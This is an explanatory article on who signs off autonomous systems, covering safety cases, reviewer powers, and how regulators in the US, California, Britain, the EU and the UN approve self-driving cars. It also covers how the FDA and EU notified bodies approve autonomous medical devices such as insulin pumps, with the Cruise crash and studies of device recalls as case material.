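# Who should be trusted to sign off on what an autonomous system is allowed to do

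## What does signing off an autonomous system involve?

Autonomous systems make decisions and act on them without a person supervising each one. Examples include self-driving cars, insulin pumps that set their own dose and armed robots that pick their own targets. Before such a system goes into service, it needs a sign-off, which is a recorded decision by a named person or body that the system may do certain things under stated conditions.

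A sign-off has to specify how much autonomy a system is allowed. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, distinguish the level of autonomy from its scope. The level is how far people can withdraw. A car whose driver must be ready to take the wheel at any moment has a lower level of autonomy than one whose passenger can sleep. The scope is how much the system does by itself. A robot vacuum cleaner that works out when cleaning will disturb its owner least, as well as crossing the room and avoiding the furniture, has a wider scope than one that only moves around the room. Widening the scope can lower the level, because the system may need help with some of the added tasks.

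In this invented example, a hospital wants a wheeled robot to carry medicines, meals and blood samples between wards. Staff load and unload the robot, but it travels unaccompanied, day and night, along the same corridors as patients and visitors, and it calls the lifts itself. All figures about the hospital and the robot are also invented.

### What the signature covers

The hospital's managers would approve the robot only for an operating envelope, which is the set of places, tasks and conditions that the approval covers. Here, that means four floors, two lifts, dry floors, loads under 30 kilograms and no children's ward. For self-driving cars, engineers call this the operational design domain. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot whose envelope lists only "doors".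 Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, can miss a see-through door, so the description has to include the material. For a shuttle bus that drives among pedestrians, the guidance recommends listing children and adults separately. But every added detail multiplies the combinations that somebody has to analyse, and eventually there are too many for anyone to analyse.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as the robot rolling at full speed towards a patient its sensors have not detected. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and both depend on the setting. Hawkins and colleagues note that a collision that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones, and that a wet floor makes the impact harder because the wheels slip under braking.

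Speed limits, bumpers and staff training lower the risk without removing it, and somebody must accept or refuse the risk remaining after all safeguards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. According to the guide, every product carries some risk, and the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards.

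The developers write a specification, which is a precise statement of what the robot must and must not do. For example, it might require a moving robot to beep whenever a person is near. Verification is checking that the system meets its specification. Here, engineers walk up to the robot a few hundred times and record whether it beeps. Validation is checking that the specification describes what people need. A robot that beeps every time passes verification, but the beep doesn't warn a patient who cannot hear it, and more beep tests would not reveal this problem.

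All of this goes into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Hawkins and colleagues recommend a pattern with two branches, one covering the system inside its envelope and the other covering what happens when it goes outside, as the delivery robot would on a freshly mopped floor.

### Four questions under one signature

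The person who signs at the end of a safety case is usually answering several questions at once:

1. Did the analysis find all the important hazards?
2. Does the system meet its specification?
3. Does it work in real use?
4. Is the remaining risk acceptable?

Part of looking for hazards is tabulating what could happen. Hawkins and colleagues take a robot that meets an object on its route and list whether the object is really there, whether the robot has registered it, what the robot then does, and what follows. In most of the dangerous rows, as expected, the robot carries on and hits something. But the table also marks as dangerous a row where the robot registers the object correctly, stops and waits, because a stopped robot is an obstruction and in a hospital might block a resuscitation team from reaching a patient. The table can never be complete, because an open environment produces more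 scenarios than anyone can write out. Reviewers can therefore have only a degree of confidence that the hazards have been found. They can raise it by running simulations, comparing the list with service records, and having people with different experience read it.

Whether the system meets its specification is the easiest of the four questions to answer. Engineers can test the system, inspect it, or attempt a formal proof, which is a mathematical demonstration, usually checked by computer, that a model of the system meets the specification under stated assumptions. The proof's value depends on how well the model and assumptions match the real system. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), a report on a seminar of academic and industrial safety specialists, describes such proofs as context-dependent rather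 than absolute and notes that somebody still has to check that the model is appropriate.

Real use is harder to define. A test team can exercise every line of the specification without ever testing the system on the third floor at visiting time. Troubitsyna and colleagues list as an open problem how to match coverage of the specification or code with coverage of the situations the system will encounter in the world.

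These three questions have factual answers that don't depend on what anyone would prefer. The lidar either detects the glass door or it doesn't, and if a reviewer gets this wrong, others can later demonstrate the mistake. The question about remaining risk is different. Even if everyone agreed that the delivery robot would spare the porters ten back injuries a year and knock over one patient every two years, further measurement couldn't settle whether the hospital should run it.

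ISO/IEC's guide ties tolerable risk to "the current values of society", cost and what is achievable. Hawkins and colleagues assume that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe", and build their argument from that definition. Whether a risk is tolerable also depends on who bears it and who benefits. According to *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, it makes a difference whether I endanger myself or somebody else to earn myself a fortune, even if the expected harm is the same. Troubitsyna and colleagues similarly doubt that a good average is enough for self-driving cars, since a lower total can conceal a shift of risk from one part of the population to another. The delivery robot shifts risk in this way, from porters to frail patients. The seminar's participants also noted that tolerance varies between industries and cultures, and that people accepted far more danger in the early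 days of steam railways than anyone would now.

A regulator can answer the value question once for a whole class of machines. A United Nations regulation on automated driving requires such systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver and to pose no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026). Whether a particular car meets that standard is then largely a question of fact, though deciding what counts as "unreasonable" still takes some judgment.

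The line between fact and value is not perfectly clean, because calling a hazard "important" already involves a judgement of what matters, and so does deciding when the evidence is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the case of an aircraft engine that may or may not have a serious defect. Grounding a sound aircraft causes a delay, while flying a defective one can kill everyone on board, so it makes sense to act on much weaker evidence of a defect than a scientist would want before announcing a discovery. How much testing is enough therefore depends on a value judgement about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Fact and value are still distinct, though, because whether the engine has a defect doesn't depend on how thoroughly the airline should look for one.

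### What a reviewer may do

People who argue that patients, engineers or soldiers "should have a say" in an approval often don't specify what kind of say. A reviewer can hold four different powers.

The weakest power is to advise, because whoever decides may ignore the adviser's concerns. A reviewer with the power to verify confirms or rejects a particular claim, for instance that the loaded robot stops within half a metre on dry linoleum. Certification is an official form of verification in which, as Fisher and colleagues define it, an independent body determines whether a system complies with the regulations. They describe the assessment as legal rather than scientific, and they found that most standards then in force barely covered autonomy. A correct certificate can therefore leave out the hazards that matter most. A reviewer with a veto can stop the approval. The last power is to accept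 the remaining risk and answer for it, including explaining why the robot was running if it knocks somebody over.

*NPR 8000.4C*, NASA's rules for managing risk, assigns these powers to different people. The project manager accepts the risk and is accountable for the decision. Specialists called technical authorities must agree first. If they refuse, the decision goes up to the next level of management, so the agency can still proceed without their agreement. Where a project endangers astronauts or pilots, their official spokesperson and their chain of supervisors must formally consent on their behalf. The head of NASA is the spokesperson for the general public.

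Similarly, the US Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* requires that a representative of the people who will use a weapon or vehicle formally agree before anyone accepts a risk graded "serious" or "high".

Under NASA's rules, the technical authorities concur that the technical case is sound, that the manager has the authority to accept the risk, and that the risk is acceptable. A specialist in propulsion or medicine is clearly qualified to judge the first, but it is less obvious why the same training should qualify anyone to judge how much danger other people ought to bear. The rules address this only partly, by having the specialists apply the balance of priorities that the agency has already set.

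### Who reviews, and what counts as catching a fault

Four groups have a plausible claim to some of these powers. Each would probably notice something about the delivery robot that the others might miss.

Domain experts are specialists in the field where the system is used or in that field's safety, such as clinicians, vehicle safety engineers or weapons testers. An infection-control doctor who reads the robot's timetable might notice that it goes from an isolation ward to a transplant ward with no cleaning in between.

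Formal methods specialists write specifications mathematically and prove things about them. Suppose the robot has two sensible rules, one to hold the lift door open until it is fully out and another to stand still when the fire alarm sounds. If the alarm sounds while the robot is crossing the threshold, it stops in the doorway and firefighters can't use the lift. Testers could run the robot for years without an alarm sounding during the three seconds it takes to cross, but a program that checks every possible order of events in a model would find the conflict quickly, if the model includes the alarm.

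Operators run, supervise or work beside the system in service. Hospital porters, for example, would know that a colleague trying to get a bed into the lift will hit a delivery robot's emergency stop to clear the way, then forget to restart it while a blood sample spoils inside. Under ISO/IEC's guide, this is reasonably foreseeable misuse, and designers should plan for it. People who have been in that hurry themselves can foresee it most easily.

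Affected laypeople, such as patients, pedestrians and civilians, bear the risks without having technical training. It might take a patient with hearing loss to point out that some people can't hear a warning beep.

The division is neater here than in a real hospital. A nurse is a domain expert who also works beside the robot, and a good safety engineer may well think of deafness. Whether a group reliably catches a kind of fault should be measured, and the measurement has several parts.

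The most obvious measure of a reviewer is the share of real faults they find. The second is the share of their reported faults that are false alarms, which matters because a reviewer who objects to everything will find every fault but help no one. The third is overlap, the extent to which a reviewer finds the same faults as someone else.

Suppose the delivery robot has 20 real faults. A safety engineer reports 15 problems, of which 12 are real, so she has found 60 per cent of the faults, and 20 per cent of her reports are false alarms. A second engineer reports 12 problems, of which 10 are real. A porter reports 10, of which only 5 are real. Individually, the porter is by far the worst reviewer, since he found a quarter of the faults and half his reports are mistaken. But 9 of the second engineer's 10 faults are already on the first engineer's list, so adding the second engineer raises the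 total only from 12 to 13. Only 1 of the porter's 5 is on that list, so adding him instead raises the total to 16. How much a panel of reviewers improves on its best member depends heavily on how much their findings overlap.

In practice, nobody knows how many faults a system has. Researchers can plant known faults and count how many a reviewer finds, but planted faults may be easier to find or odder than natural ones. They can treat everything that any reviewer found as the total, but this inflates every reviewer's score because it leaves out the faults that all of them missed. Or they can wait for accidents to reveal missed faults. A plain count also gives a misspelt label the same weight as a fault that makes a robot drive down the stairs, so a reviewer's score means little without some account of how serious the faults were.

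How much a false alarm matters depends on how much power the person raising it has. If the porter can only advise, his five mistaken reports take up an engineer's afternoon. If he can veto the robot, any one of them could keep a useful robot out of the hospital, and the porters would go on hurting their backs.

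## Who approves a self-driving car for public roads?

A company that wants to run driverless taxis usually needs one permission for the vehicle and another for the service. The vehicle permission covers the car's brakes, lights and crash protection and, in some countries, how well it drives. The service permission covers where the company may carry passengers and on what terms. Different bodies give these permissions, and in the United States the manufacturer normally approves its own vehicle.

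### Self-certification in the United States

Under a 1966 law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and label each vehicle to show this. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, doesn't approve models before they go on sale, but it buys some cars afterwards and tests them.

The standards cover equipment, and none of them tests whether software drives well, so a company can add self-driving software to a car with a steering wheel and pedals without any federal official approving the software. Waymo, the Alphabet company that dominates the American market, runs cars with ordinary controls. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to stop requiring hand or foot brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance, but NHTSA called whether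 they brake at the right moment "an independent question", according to the law firm Covington's overview *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

Amazon's Zoox builds a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox first certified on its own that the vehicle met federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigated whether it could do so. NHTSA ended the dispute in August 2025 by granting an exemption for research and demonstration, according to Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Grants First-Ever U.S. Exemption for Purpose-Built Robotaxi Fleet* (2025). In return, Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles complied with the standards.

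Zoox needed a second exemption to charge for rides, and NHTSA granted it on 30 July 2026. The exemption covers parts of eight standards. NHTSA granted it after finding that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies, according to its *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*. More than a hundred people and organisations had commented on the application. Covington lists Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the American Foundation for the Blind among the supporters, and organised labour among the critics.

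Zoox may now deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes the main conditions. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, the cars may not run in adverse weather, and children under eight may not ride alone. Zoox must report monthly on lane departures, traffic citations and times the self-driving system disengaged. NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the permission, or order the whole fleet to stop if it sees an imminent danger.

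This is a sign-off in the full sense, but Zoox needed it because its car has no steering wheel. A company with equally untried software in a conventional car would not have needed it.

For those companies, federal control comes mostly after something has gone wrong. They must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate and order a recall if it finds a safety defect, though manufacturers usually recall vehicles themselves first. The remedy for a self-driving car is often new software. Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* mentions a recent example, a Zoox recall over how its cars navigate heavy smoke. In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating another developer, Avride, after crashes in Texas. After watching footage and reading Avride's own incident reports, the agency questioned whether the system could change lanes competently or respond to objects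 partly blocking its lane.

NHTSA has not yet written a test of driving competence. The agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first performance standards. In June 2026 NHTSA dropped a plan for a voluntary federal oversight programme. Companies had indicated that few of them would join, and safety advocates thought a voluntary scheme was too weak.

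### California's permits

States can add their own requirements, and California divides the job between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, meaning use by the public. A safety driver does not prevent every crash. In 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger carriers, then decides whether a company may carry passengers in its self-driving cars and charge fares.

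To get a deployment permit in California, a manufacturer describes the conditions in which its vehicles are designed to operate and certifies that it is satisfied, based on its own testing, that they are safe for public roads. The DMV reviews the application and can ask for more information, but the evidence comes from the applicant. Each agency can suspend or revoke the permits it issues.

In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire service and some residents had objected.

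### Authorisation in Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a minister, the Secretary of State for Transport, decides whether to authorise a vehicle as self-driving. The vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

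Parliament also settled part of the question of acceptable risk in the Act, which says that the government's safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Those principles were still a draft in September 2026, when the transport technology association ITS UK supported them in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so the most important British approval can't be given yet.

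The government opened one part early, in May 2026, when it began letting companies apply for a permit to carry passengers without a driver. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that nobody had used this route by 4 September. The first service in London, which Uber runs with cars from the British developer Wayve, holds ordinary private hire licences, which legally require a human driver.

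In London, the government can grant a passenger permit only if Transport for London, the city's transport authority, consents. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that the city should have full control over these permits, as it does for taxis. The committee was not convinced that safety figures from American cities would apply to London. A safety record covers only the conditions the cars drove in, so a company that moves to a new city has to argue that the differences don't matter.

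Transport for London has promised to publish guidance on how it will decide, but has given no date. The government lets it consider how well a service fits local policy, so it can weigh delays to buses or access for wheelchair users, which a vehicle engineer wouldn't normally assess.

### Type approval in the EU and under UN rules

In the European Union, a manufacturer must get approval before selling a new type of car. It applies to the approval authority of one member state, such as the RDW in the Netherlands. The authority's engineers, or a testing organisation it appoints as its "technical service", examine the documents and test sample vehicles. If they are satisfied, the authority issues a certificate, and the other member states accept cars of that type without repeating the assessment.

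The EU has had type approval rules for automated driving since 2022. An amendment that took effect in March 2026 added detailed requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* describes the amendment as a step from small pilots to the mass market. Approval authorities or their technical services assess whether those requirements are met (European Commission, 2026).

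The authority that issued a certificate can withdraw it. Other member states can restrict a vehicle they find dangerous, and the Commission can then order measures across the EU. A certificate doesn't entitle anyone to run a taxi service, because member states keep control of local traffic and transport. In Germany, for example, a regional authority has to approve the area where driverless vehicles operate.

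In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two sets of rules with largely the same technical content. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains how they differ. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's certificates. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, is for countries to write into their own law, and they can keep self-certification. The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation, but it has no legal force there unless NHTSA makes its own rule.

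Regulation 185 is not in force yet either. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

Under these rules, manufacturers will have to submit a safety case and show that they have a system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists simulation, test tracks and real roads as sources of evidence. The car must also record data about its driving, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting after the sale. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single numerical threshold. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules depend less on strict pass/fail tests than on the safety case, safety management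 and monitoring in service, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

That makes the approving engineers' work harder. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a stopping distance, but judging whether 500 simulated junctions adequately represent those of a real city takes experience, and two competent engineers might disagree. At a drafting session, Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also bind countries that merely accept certificates from elsewhere. Britain's representative replied that they bind only the authority granting the approval. Many countries could therefore rely on one office's assessment of a safety case without having anyone of their own who can check it.

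### What UL 4600 leaves open

If approval depends on a safety case, somebody has to define what a good one contains, and the best-known attempt is UL 4600. UL, an American standards organisation, first published it in 2020 as the *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*. US federal law doesn't require companies to follow it.

A developer that follows the standard has to write a safety case for the whole product, including maintenance, software updates and the people who interact with it. The standard contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each item or explain why it doesn't apply. The developer also has to choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption once the cars are in service. For example, if the safety case assumes that the car almost never loses track of a cyclist at night, the developer has to count how often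 this happens and revisit the safety case if the count is too high.

An independent assessor must check the safety case. The assessor can work for the developer but must be independent of the team that built the system. An employee has the advantage of knowing where the test records are and which engineer to ask, but also depends on the company for a salary and may find it hard to delay a launch that the chief executive has already announced.

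UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk, no maximum crash rate and no minimum number of test miles. The developer states its own target, and the assessor judges whether the argument and evidence show that the car meets it. An assessor could therefore correctly pass a safety case whose target most pedestrians would reject. Someone else has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Who approves a self-driving car depends on the country. For an ordinary-looking car in an American state without a permit system, the company's executives decide, and regulators can only disagree afterwards. NHTSA decided whether to allow Zoox's vehicle by comparing it with one that meets the usual standards. In Britain and under the UN rules, politicians and diplomats have set the benchmark of a competent human driver, and a minister or approval authority applies it.

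The authority applying the benchmark still has to decide whether a fleet with a good average may shift risk onto pedestrians, and how sure it must be that a fleet meets the benchmark. Deaths are so rare per mile driven that a new fleet can't have driven far enough to show from its own record that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. The authority also has to decide how much to rely on simulations and minor collisions instead.

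### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after side impacts. So the car set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

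Cruise staff met several regulators the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video Cruise showed DMV officials ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise didn't tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October.

Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself". Poor internet connections had interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody had mentioned the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established intent to deceive.

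Cruise's written reports to NHTSA described the crash but left out the dragging. That omission was harder to excuse because a bad connection could not explain it. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. Two months later, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It found that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The Public Utilities Commission suspended the company's driverless passenger service the same day. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds to a collision. General Motors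 stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

Two California agencies took the cars off the road within about three weeks, so the state's system worked in that respect. But during those weeks, every car in the fleet could have made the same mistake, and the DMV found out only because another agency mentioned it. The DMV had relied on Cruise's account twice, first when it accepted the company's certificate that the cars were safe, and again when it asked what had happened. Such accounts can be incomplete because a company may overlook a hazard before launch or have a reason to hide one afterwards. The UN rules and UL 4600 also depend on the developer, which writes the safety case and collects most of the evidence for it.

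Regulators need the developer's account because nobody else knows the system as well, but they can make it easier to check. The Zoox exemption requires crash data, video and police reports within fixed periods, which leaves less room for a selective summary. It would be better still if regulators could copy the recordings directly from the car, and if police and fire crews reported to them separately. Neither measure would have revealed before the crash that the software could mistake a person under the car for a side impact. Discovering that would have required somebody outside the design team to think of the case and test it.

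Executives, ministers and heads of agencies make the final decision to accept the risk, and they may not belong to any of the four groups that contribute to that decision.

| Group | Part in approving a self-driving car | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | Write the safety case for the developer; check it as assessors or as engineers at an approval authority | Verify; those who work for an authority can help refuse or withdraw approval |
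| Formal methods specialists | May supply proofs as evidence, though none of these systems requires a proof | None of their own |
| Operators | Serve as safety drivers and remote assistants; their work produces some of the incident data | Advise at most |
| Affected laypeople | Comment on US exemptions and permits; local bodies such as Transport for London act for them | Advise; in London, a veto through the transport authority |

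## Who approves a medical device that makes its own decisions?

In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medicines and medical devices, before it can sell an insulin pump that sets its own dose. In much of the country, no official has to approve self-driving software before a company puts it on the road.

An automated insulin delivery system treats type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. A sensor under the skin measures blood sugar every five minutes, software predicts where the level is heading, and a pump raises or lowers the dose without the wearer's confirmation. The system can make 288 decisions a day. Too much insulin can kill the wearer overnight, and too little can kill within days. No doctor could check each dose, so the approval has to cover all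 of them in advance.

### Three routes to the American market

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Manufacturers can sell most class I devices, such as elastic bandages, without any review. A class II device usually needs 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law. The manufacturer has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, meaning that it has the same purpose and that any technical differences raise no new kind of safety question. Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves, are the riskiest and need premarket approval. For this, the manufacturer must give reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective, usually through clinical trials.

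A new type of device starts in class III because there is nothing to compare it with. Its manufacturer can ask for a De Novo classification, which moves the type into a lower class if FDA finds that general rules, alone or with rules written for that type (called special controls), can control the risks. Other manufacturers can then seek clearance by comparing their products with the new one.

FDA staff make the final decision under all three routes. For some clearances, a private reviewer accredited by FDA can make the first assessment.

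Automated insulin delivery has gone through all three FDA review routes. In 2016, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G got premarket approval after a three-month trial in 123 people, with no comparison group. In 2019, FDA gave Tandem's Control-IQ software a De Novo classification. In a six-month trial, researchers had randomly assigned 168 people to Control-IQ or to a pump without it. The Control-IQ group's time in the healthy blood sugar range rose from 61 to 71 per cent, while the other group's stayed at 59 per cent. FDA put the new device type in class II, with special controls that require clinical data.

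Beta Bionics got clearance for its iLet system in 2023, after testing it in a 13-week randomised trial with more than 300 people. The iLet is more autonomous than its predecessors because the wearer enters only a body weight to start and then reports the rough size of each meal.

The system that took the strictest route therefore had the weakest trial of the three, and the most autonomous one took the easiest route. Clearance came with good evidence here because FDA had required that evidence for this type of device. FDA does not require it for most class II software. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) points out that clearance does not require manufacturers to run new tests on people. Because each device can be cleared by resembling the one before, if the first in a line had thin evidence, later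 ones can be cleared with equally thin evidence.

FDA may start to consider autonomy more directly. In August 2026, it asked for comments on a discussion paper about how to regulate devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper sorts these devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which supports the idea. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

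### Advisory panels

The FDA can take a difficult application to a panel of outside experts. *Procedures for Meetings of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee* (2017), an FDA document, lists 17 panels for different specialties. The FDA may consult one when a technology is new, when trial results leave it unclear whether the benefits outweigh the risks, or when the data have serious gaps. A manufacturer seeking premarket approval can also insist on a panel, unless one has already reviewed much the same information.

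At least two voting members of an FDA device panel must have relevant clinical expertise, and at least one must know the technology. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) covers 49 meetings held between 2011 and 2016. Physicians made up 75 per cent of the voting members and biostatisticians 12 per cent. The other 13 per cent included engineers, epidemiologists and bioethicists. A panel on an insulin system could meet the legal minimum with a single technical expert, who might know a lot about pumps but little about the software that controls them.

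Consumer, patient and industry representatives may sit on a panel, but they don't vote. They can question the evidence and sum up their views before the vote. Voting members generally can't have a financial interest in the outcome unless the FDA grants a waiver, while industry representatives face looser rules.

The manufacturer and FDA staff each present for an hour or more, and members of the public can speak at an open hearing. Voting members don't seem to pay much attention to the hearing. Maisel-Campbell and colleagues found that voting members questioned public speakers at only 10 of the 49 meetings, and patients at only two.

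On an application for premarket approval, panel members vote on whether the device is safe, whether it is effective, and whether its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. They vote at the same time and in public, then explain their answers. Anyone who votes no must say whether restrictions, such as a narrower group of patients, would change that answer. Weighing benefits against risks involves values as well as facts, yet the panel's patient representatives can't vote. FDA can still learn about patients' values through studies of which risks they would accept.

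FDA doesn't have to follow an advisory panel's vote. In 2004, a panel voted five to two in favour of an implanted nerve stimulator for depression, but FDA's reviewers thought the evidence was too weak and the agency turned the device down. In 2005, the head of FDA's device centre made the final decision to approve it, overruling more than 20 staff members.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA normally approves a device as it is at the time of review. The manufacturer must apply again if it later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Developers who keep retraining their software on new data therefore have to either freeze a program they know how to improve or wait for a new decision on each such change.

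Since December 2022, American law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve such changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for a description of each change, the method for making and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. The 2025 edition keeps these three parts.

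In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, an intensive care monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain the software to reduce false alarms. It may release the new version only if false alarms fall significantly and the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies, within a margin set beforehand. If the retrained software can also predict emergencies, the manufacturer can't add that use without a new application, however well it works, because the plan contains no tests for it.

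A manufacturer has to follow the plan for testing as well as for the change itself. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings as planned, but judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. The manufacturer probably has to apply again.

FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change. Updates can differ between hospitals or patients, so two machines of the same model, with the same approval, could give different advice about similar patients.

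These plans give the manufacturer more responsibility for verification. FDA checks the proposed tests, but the manufacturer runs them and decides whether an update has passed. FDA does not intend to review those updates again when the manufacturer next applies. Patients get improvements sooner but depend on the manufacturer's honesty and competence, as the public did with Cruise's driverless cars.

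The manufacturer's internal quality controls therefore matter a great deal. FDA must refuse premarket approval, including approval of the plan, if those controls fall short of the rules. It can generally refuse clearance on that ground only when the failure is likely to create a serious risk to health. The law requires a competitor seeking clearance to compare its device with the version FDA reviewed before the updates, so unreviewed updates don't become the benchmark for other products.

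### Private certifiers in Europe

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a device above the lowest risk class usually hires a notified body, a certifier that a national authority has designated and supervises. Most are private companies, such as TÜV SÜD. The certifier audits the manufacturer's quality controls, examines the technical and clinical evidence, and issues a certificate. Once the manufacturer signs a declaration that the device complies with the law, it can sell the device across the EU. No central EU agency approves devices. National authorities can order a dangerous device off the market, but they don't approve it beforehand.

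The EU's device risk classes depend more on autonomy than FDA's do. EU law puts closed-loop systems, which measure the patient and adjust treatment themselves, in the highest risk class. An automated insulin system therefore gets the strictest review in Europe, while FDA can clear one in its middle risk class.

Critics object that notified bodies compete for fees from the companies they judge. A certifier that asks for another year of trials may lose the customer to one that doesn't. The best-known failure involved the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them worldwide. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality controls, and PIP hid the silicone during audits it knew were coming. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty under the law then in force to make surprise visits or test products,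 but that they did have to act on signs of trouble.

Rules that have applied since 2021 require unannounced audits and forbid certifiers to tie staff pay to assessment results. A manufacturer must also disclose if another notified body has refused its device. Defenders add that certifiers employ specialists a small country's regulator could not afford, and that manufacturers' fees also help pay for the FDA's reviews.

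The comparison with FDA is limited because a manufacturer that dislikes FDA's decision can't apply to a rival agency. Letting companies choose their reviewer is a bigger problem than having them pay for the review. The disclosure rule makes it harder for a company to try another certifier after a refusal, but the company can still avoid certifiers known to be strict.

### Recalls and the testing behind them

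Recalls soon after clearance can indicate problems that the approval process missed. Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3 per cent) had 182 recalls between them, including 109 for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for cleared devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

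*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8 per cent). The recall rate was 2.6 per cent for the 505 devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8 per cent for the 218 without one, and 7.2 per cent for the 180 for which this information was missing.

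The link looked weaker once the researchers allowed for other differences between the devices. Those with missing information had about 1.4 times the recall rate of the others, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. Products that combined software with hardware had about 4.5 times the recall rate of software alone, which makes sense because they have more parts that can fail.

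Both teams started from the FDA's public list, so they studied largely the same devices, and their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Recalls are also an imperfect count of faults because somebody has to notice the fault first. A program that misses slightly too many tumours could stay in use for years without a recall. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but had 92 per cent of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early, but these companies may also have more customers to report problems.

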